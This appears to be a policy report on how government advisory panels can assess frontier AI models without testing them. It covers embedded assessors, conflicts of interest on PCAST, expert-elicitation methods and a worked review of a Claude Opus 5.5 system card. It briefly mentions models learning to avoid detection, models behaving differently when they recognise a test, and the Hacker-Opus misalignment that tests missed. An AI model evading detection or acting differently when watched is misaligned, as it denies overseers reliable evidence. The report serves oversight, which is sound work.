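If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo may publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

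Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said staff help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

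In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this area at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools that matter most for assessing safety claims.

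Part of this defence is reasonable. A short pilot with a narrow question can still produce a useful answer, and Apollo will see training data and intermediate versions that outside testers rarely get. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the terms, because Altman had set a standard himself and Anthropic had come much closer to it a month earlier. The restriction on Transluce is particularly awkward because outsiders cannot test internal-only models, which are a large part of the reason for putting assessors inside a company.

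### Capture, secrets and payment

Assessors who share an office with the people they assess may become reluctant to embarrass them. They may also want a job at the company, or fear that a harsh report will end their access. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and requiring a waiting period before they can join the company or a competitor. American law imposes a one-year waiting period of this kind on certain senior bank examiners.

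Rotating assessors slows short reviews because each replacement has to learn the company's systems. Colleagues who do not work at the company could instead review the findings periodically, which would disrupt the work less. The experienced assessors would stay in place, and someone less attached to the company would read their conclusions.

METR's record is mildly encouraging. In May, before it had employee-level access, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later, but one case cannot show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release.

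A company can also influence assessors through its employees. OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers over improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more cautious with assessors, and assessors would struggle to tell if someone was holding back.

Companies have legitimate secrets to protect. An assessor may overhear plans unrelated to safety, and a court may later order the assessor to hand over notes. Working on site reduces some of these risks because the company can supply the laptops, log activity and forbid assessors from taking copies out of the building. METR's experience supports such precautions. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

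Payment is easier to regulate. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to avoid significant commercial ties with the company and any payment that depends on the outcome. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Even that help can be worth a lot. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident, for example, cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Goodfire has a different commercial connection to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

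Independent funding helps an assessor refuse bad terms. METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But few organisations can do this work, and METR now has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a type of risk, governments could receive false reassurance about both companies.

### What a government panel could ask for

Embedded assessors could be most useful to a panel with two weeks to advise on a model by helping it interpret other people's tests. For example, if a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better, they could help settle METR's worry that the new model had merely learned to avoid detection. An assessor who followed the training might know when the bad behaviour faded and what the company had changed just before.

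The panel could put these questions to them:

- Which version of the model did you examine, and how does it differ from the one the company will release?
- What did you ask to see, and what did the company refuse?
- Did any redaction weaken the evidence for your conclusions?
- Which of your recommendations has the company not carried out?
- Which conclusions depend on evidence that we cannot see?

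Assessors could answer some of these questions without breaking their agreements. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo may explain the conditions of its work. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, as it did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*. But a panel member's security clearance would not allow an assessor to share the confidential evidence itself, because the assessor owes secrecy to the company under a contract.

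Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms mention no government recipient. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors eventually report exceptionally serious problems to a government body if the company's board fails to act. They left this out of their starting recommendations because companies might refuse to join a voluntary scheme if assessors could report them to the authorities. Assessors would keep any whistleblowing rights the law gives them, but those rights only protect people who choose to speak, so an advisory panel could not use them to require an answer.

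Existing laws deal with related matters but do not give an advisory panel the findings. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send a state office their own summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law's safety provisions. This is closer to the check that thezvi found missing at OpenAI. The White House accord, which OpenAI says its programme supports, is voluntary.

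The EU has the strongest position because the Commission could probably use its powers under the AI Act to obtain an assessor's report, at least for a model the Act covers. The scientific panel could ask it to do so. Panels elsewhere would need a right to the report written into the agreement between the company and its assessors. The agreement could name the government body, define what counts as serious enough to report, and specify what the company may still redact. If the parties settled these terms before a model arrived, the panel would not have to spend its two weeks negotiating for an existing report.

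## Panels that judge a model without testing it

On 15 October 2026, a White House task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on AI risk. PCAST consists of volunteers from outside the federal government and runs no tests. Like most advisory bodies, it has to judge models on evidence from developers, testing institutes and outside assessors such as METR. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools on the day the task force made its request.

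### The President's science council

The task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned the report at its first official meeting. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". This scope is broader than that of the June executive order, which defined dangerous models by cyber capability alone. The White House account that NDTV relayed names no model, so the council could meet its mandate by writing about AI risk in general.

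The task force must also write its own report. It has 120 days to assess the risks and decide what responsibility the federal government should take for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so they end on 12 February 2027. The White House account gives no deadline for the council, but the council's report would have to arrive well before that date to influence the task force's.

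The White House named the council's first 13 members in March. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) points out that almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies. Only John Martinis, a physicist, came from a university. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives. None of the 13 holds a post in biosecurity or model evaluation. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments, which could fill those gaps.

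Several members have a commercial interest in the council's judgment. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and both companies build frontier models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell sell the hardware. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that nearly every member had "a direct financial stake" in the policies the council advises on, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. The article also reported that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Before the appointments, House Democrats had written to the White House asking about the council's membership and plans, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*.

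These ties are also useful, because people who run AI companies know how developers test models internally and can get technical answers by phoning their own staff. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose agents caused the summer's best-known incidents, has an executive among the 13, so the council would rely partly on their competitors and suppliers to judge them. The council could let members with a stake supply facts and leave the conclusions to others, although a strict rule would leave much of the drafting to Martinis.

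The council's co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, who had opposed even a voluntary government review of new models. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Sacks also sits on the task force. He therefore belongs to the body that commissioned the report and, unless his role has changed since March, helps lead the council that writes it. Kratsios may be more useful to the council as a source of evidence, because three senior officials from the American testing institute were reportedly going to work under him. He could ask for the test results that the institute no longer publishes.

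The task force will need outside evidence too. According to MeriTalk, vice chair Scott Kupor told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This system could give the council data on model control that it could not get from system cards, but it may not produce much before February.

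The same is true of the audits under the White House accord. Companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor, which leaves six weeks before the task force's deadline. According to CNA, they promised on 3 December to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January. By the task force's deadline, an auditor could confirm that a company has adopted a standard, but would have had little time to see whether it works.

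On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described the council's report as commissioned. The public record of the task force's work since then covers companies' promises and contains no findings from the council.

### Short updates to a yearly report

The International AI Safety Report is the largest standing attempt to judge AI risk from other people's evidence. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025. By autumn its chapter on capabilities was badly out of date, because it predated most of the year's progress in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

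The solution was a pair of "key updates", each short and limited to part of the full report's subject. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed 41 days later, and the next full edition came ten weeks after that. This shows that an existing team with an agreed method can publish something every couple of months, whereas a new panel would first have to find its members. The intervals don't show how long each document took to write, since work on one can begin before the previous one is finished.

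A small writing group under Bengio drafted the updates from published research and companies' own reports, without running new tests. Drawing on many sources makes it easier to notice when separate results point the same way, which individual testers often neglect to do. For example, the first update brought together several developers' decisions to add safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. One such decision could reflect a single company's caution, but a minister has better reason to take the conclusion seriously when several companies reach it from their own tests.

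The updates describe evidence as limited or mixed and record where experts disagree, but they do not rate confidence in each finding on a fixed scale. This keeps them readable, though two officials can read the same sentence and form quite different ideas of how likely something is.

Even two months is too long for evaluating a single release, and a document that covers the whole field will contain little about any one model. A panel could start from the latest update and spend its time on what is new.

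Advisers can make broad recommendations without assessing any particular model. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They called for stronger testing and human oversight of deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, and said Europe must be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. These recommendations concern how to make decisions and would apply to whichever model came out next, so a minister who has to decide about one model within days needs more specific advice.

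### Advice by letter in the Covid-19 pandemic

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, produced that kind of narrow advice in spring 2020. Their normal reports can take a year or more. When Covid-19 spread, they set up a standing committee on emerging infectious diseases under Harvey Fineberg, a former president of their medical branch. Federal officials sent the committee questions, and it replied with letters called rapid expert consultations. A letter dated 1 April addressed whether breathing and talking spread the virus, one dated 7 April addressed whether warm weather would slow it, and one dated 8 April addressed whether fabric masks work.

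An official asked one question, and a few committee members gathered the evidence and drafted an answer of several pages, consulting outside specialists when needed. Other experts reviewed the draft before it went out, and the Academies published the letter. The committee had already recruited its members, so it did not have to search for experts each time.

The letter on masks is a good example of restraint. It reported that laboratory studies suggested fabric masks could reduce the spread of larger droplets, but that there was little evidence on the smaller particles that people without symptoms might breathe out. The panel concluded that it could not assess the size of any benefit. It gave no advice for or against masks, because that choice also depended on costs and on how people would behave.

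The letter also came too late for one decision, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, five days before the letter was dated. Even a committee that works in days can miss a deadline if it receives the question late. A government should therefore agree with its AI panel beforehand on what would trigger a question, such as a developer's notice that a release is four weeks away.

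Virologists could also find much of the evidence on the virus in papers that anyone could read, whereas the most important evidence on a new AI model often belongs to its developer. The law also bars people with a relevant conflict of interest from the Academies' committees, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it. Applying that test to PCAST's first 13 members would have raised many questions.

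### Checking what a developer has reported

A panel with no laboratory can use STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, as a checklist for reading a system card. It is meant for developers writing model reports and for outsiders judging whether those reports contain enough detail. It deals first with benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

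STREAM groups its criteria under six headings. The questions in the right-hand column are ones that a panel could ask under each.

| STREAM heading | What a panel could ask |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which harmful act does the test stand for, and who would attempt it? |
| Test construction and scoring | Who wrote the questions, how many are there, and who or what marked the answers? |
| Elicitation | Which version did the testers use, with what tools, and could it refuse? |
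| Model performance | What were the scores, over how many runs, and with what margin of error? |
| Baselines | How did experts, novices or earlier models do on the same test? |
| Interpretation | What result would have changed the developer's conclusion? |

The last question is the most useful when time is short. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 62% on a biology test and concludes that the risk is acceptable. If the developer had decided beforehand that 60% would be worrying, the panel can find the contradiction within an hour. If it had set no threshold, 62% supports the conclusion no better than 42% or 82% would, because the developer could have drawn the same conclusion from any of these scores.

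A checklist measures how fully a developer reports a test, so a weak test can still score well. A school-level chemistry quiz, for example, could satisfy every heading except relevance and still reveal nothing about a model's ability to help with weapons. A panel could also mark down a good test, because developers leave out some details of biological tests that could help an attacker. Since a missing item may have been withheld for this reason, the panel should ask for it in private before counting it against the company.

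Two members can score the same claim separately and compare their answers, which takes a day or two and shows which criteria they interpreted differently. Adding the answers into a single mark would be a mistake, because a total of "19 out of 25" doesn't show which criteria the report failed to meet, and some gaps are more serious than others. Lacking a comparison group, for example, is worse than leaving out the number of runs.

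### Collecting estimates from experts

Checklists show what evidence exists, but a panel will often also have to estimate something that nobody has measured. In an open discussion, the most senior or most confident member tends to set the figure. The IDEA protocol, which ecologists and risk analysts use, is designed to limit this. Members investigate the question and give private estimates, discuss the differences, and then estimate again in private. A facilitator then aggregates the second round of estimates.

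A panel needs a question whose answer could later be checked. "How dangerous is this model at hacking?" is too vague. The panel could instead be asked, "If the UK institute gave this model ten attempts at The Last Ones, how many would it finish?" That question would work because the institute might run the test and show which panelists were right.

Each expert gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value L, a highest plausible value U, a best guess B, and the confidence C that the true value lies between L and U. People choose different levels of C, so the facilitator stretches or shrinks every range to a common level S, often 80%:

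L′ = B − (B − L) × S/C

U′ = B + (U − B) × S/C

An expert might guess 4 finished attempts, with 60% confidence that the number will fall between 2 and 7. At 80% confidence, the range becomes 1.3 to 8, which is a third wider. A panel that didn't convert its experts' ranges to the same confidence level could mistake a narrower range for better knowledge.

Roger Cooke's classical model goes further and weights experts by their accuracy on test questions whose answers the facilitator already knows. The experts give a range for each answer, and those whose 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten get more weight, as long as the ranges are not uselessly wide. This suits frontier models quite well, since earlier models' scores can be used for plenty of test questions. Writing the questions takes time, so the panel should do it between reviews.

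More experts do not necessarily mean more information. If n experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Members who have all read the same system card will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Thirteen experts are then worth 1.9 independent ones, and 60 experts, the size of the EU's scientific panel, are worth 2.0. The figure of 0.5 is only an assumption, but the pattern holds for any substantial correlation. A panel in that position gains more from one person who has seen different evidence, such as an outside tester, than from another dozen readers of the same document.

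A serious objection is that precise-looking averages can make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. Publishing the spread of estimates helps. If half the members put the chance of some harm near 2% and the rest near 30%, the average of 16% is close to nobody's estimate, and the panel should tell the minister about the split and what causes it.

### Saying how sure the panel is

Experts who agree on the evidence can still mislead officials through their choice of words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and American intelligence agencies have both assigned probability ranges to common words, but their ranges differ.

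| Word | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

This could cause trouble for PCAST, whose report goes to a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on his agencies' scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The council could avoid the confusion by printing the percentage next to the word.

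Both systems separate confidence from probability. The IPCC bases confidence on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. A panel might put the chance that a model could complete some attack at 70% after three hundred test runs, or after reading one paragraph in a system card. In the second case, a single new result could change the estimate a lot, and an official deciding whether to wait for further tests needs to know that. The intelligence agencies also tell analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

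Agreement can be a weak guide when the people who agree share an interest. If most of a council's members sell AI products or invest in them, their unanimous view that a risk is low should raise confidence less than the same view from people with nothing at stake.

On 3 December, after the meeting on the accord, the White House issued an ungraded judgement. It said officials and companies had reiterated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That would be true even if the discoveries threatened a few systems immediately, or every system in three years. The statement also gave no probability or level of confidence. A graded judgement would have stated separately the chance of a serious break within a year, which systems it would affect, and how much evidence the government had. Some of that may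 be secret, but the government could have given a confidence level without revealing much.

### Claude Opus 5.5: three claims in ten working days

A panel without a laboratory would have to judge documents like Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the card's subjects matter most to a government: chemical and biological weapons, how far the model speeds up AI research, and the risk of misalignment. The steps below show how a panel could assess Anthropic's claims on each. They do not give a verdict on the model.

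| Working days | What the panel does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Two members check each claim against the six headings, separately |
| 3 | The panel sends written questions to Anthropic and to anyone outside who tested the model |
| 4–5 | Members give their first private estimates |
| 6–7 | The answers arrive, and members telephone the testers |
| 8 | Members discuss their differences and estimate again |
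| 9 | Outside reviewers read the draft |
| 10 | The panel delivers its findings |

Members make their first estimates before the answers arrive so that the panel can see how much the answers change those estimates. If nobody's estimate changes, either the answers contained nothing new or the members had already made up their minds.

The wording of each finding depends on what the card and the replies contain.

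| Claim | Outside confirmation to look for | If the evidence is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A reviewer who tested this version and may publish freely | "The tests support the claim for these tasks and this version." | "Anthropic makes this claim. We could not confirm it." |
| AI research speed-up | Measured output, or a review of the underlying data | "The model speeds up these tasks by about this much." | "Staff report a speed-up. Its effect on research as a whole is unknown." |
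| Misalignment risk | Assessors who saw training, internal use and monitoring | "The known checks found no severe problem. Our confidence is low to moderate." | "The evidence does not support a conclusion of low risk." |

On chemical and biological weapons, the panel should first ask which version of the model was tested and what the comparison group was. It should also ask whether any outside reviewer needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

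The panel may be able to reach a stronger conclusion about danger than about safety. If Opus 5.5 does at least as well on similar biology tasks as the models in the British institute's virus-planning trial, the panel can say that Opus 5.5 without safeguards would probably help novices about as much as those models did. The panel would need a new uplift study to say that Opus 5.5 helps less. The comparison also wouldn't show how well the safeguards work for customers using the released product.

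**AI research speed-up.** Claims about research are easy to misread because speeding up one task does not speed up a whole project to the same degree. If a model makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A project goes only 1.8 times faster when half of the work is sped up tenfold, and 3.6 times faster when four-fifths of it is. So the panel should ask which tasks Anthropic measured, what share of research time they take, and whether anything else, such as computing power, is limiting the pace of the work.

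Staff surveys need particular care. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 answer no. Even if the 20 were a random sample, up to about 14% of the staff could think otherwise. The researchers may also disagree about what "replace" means, and they know that a yes could have consequences for their employer. A panel can draw good questions from METR's May criticism of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, but it can't use that criticism to confirm anything about the new model, because it came out four months before the Opus 5.5 card.

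A panel of readers can contribute least on claims about misalignment. The relevant evidence is in training records, internal logs and the company's monitoring, and a model may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In the earlier case of Hacker-Opus, Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, which is reason enough for a panel not to express high confidence based on such tests alone.

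METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began in October, too late to contribute to a card published in September. The panel should ask METR whether it has examined Opus 5.5 since then and whether it agrees with the card. If METR has not examined the model, the panel can still check whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from the evidence in the card, and identify the assumption on which that conclusion most depends. Often this will be that the model behaves in internal use as it does in tests. The panel cannot verify that by reading the card, but it can name the logs that someone with access should check.
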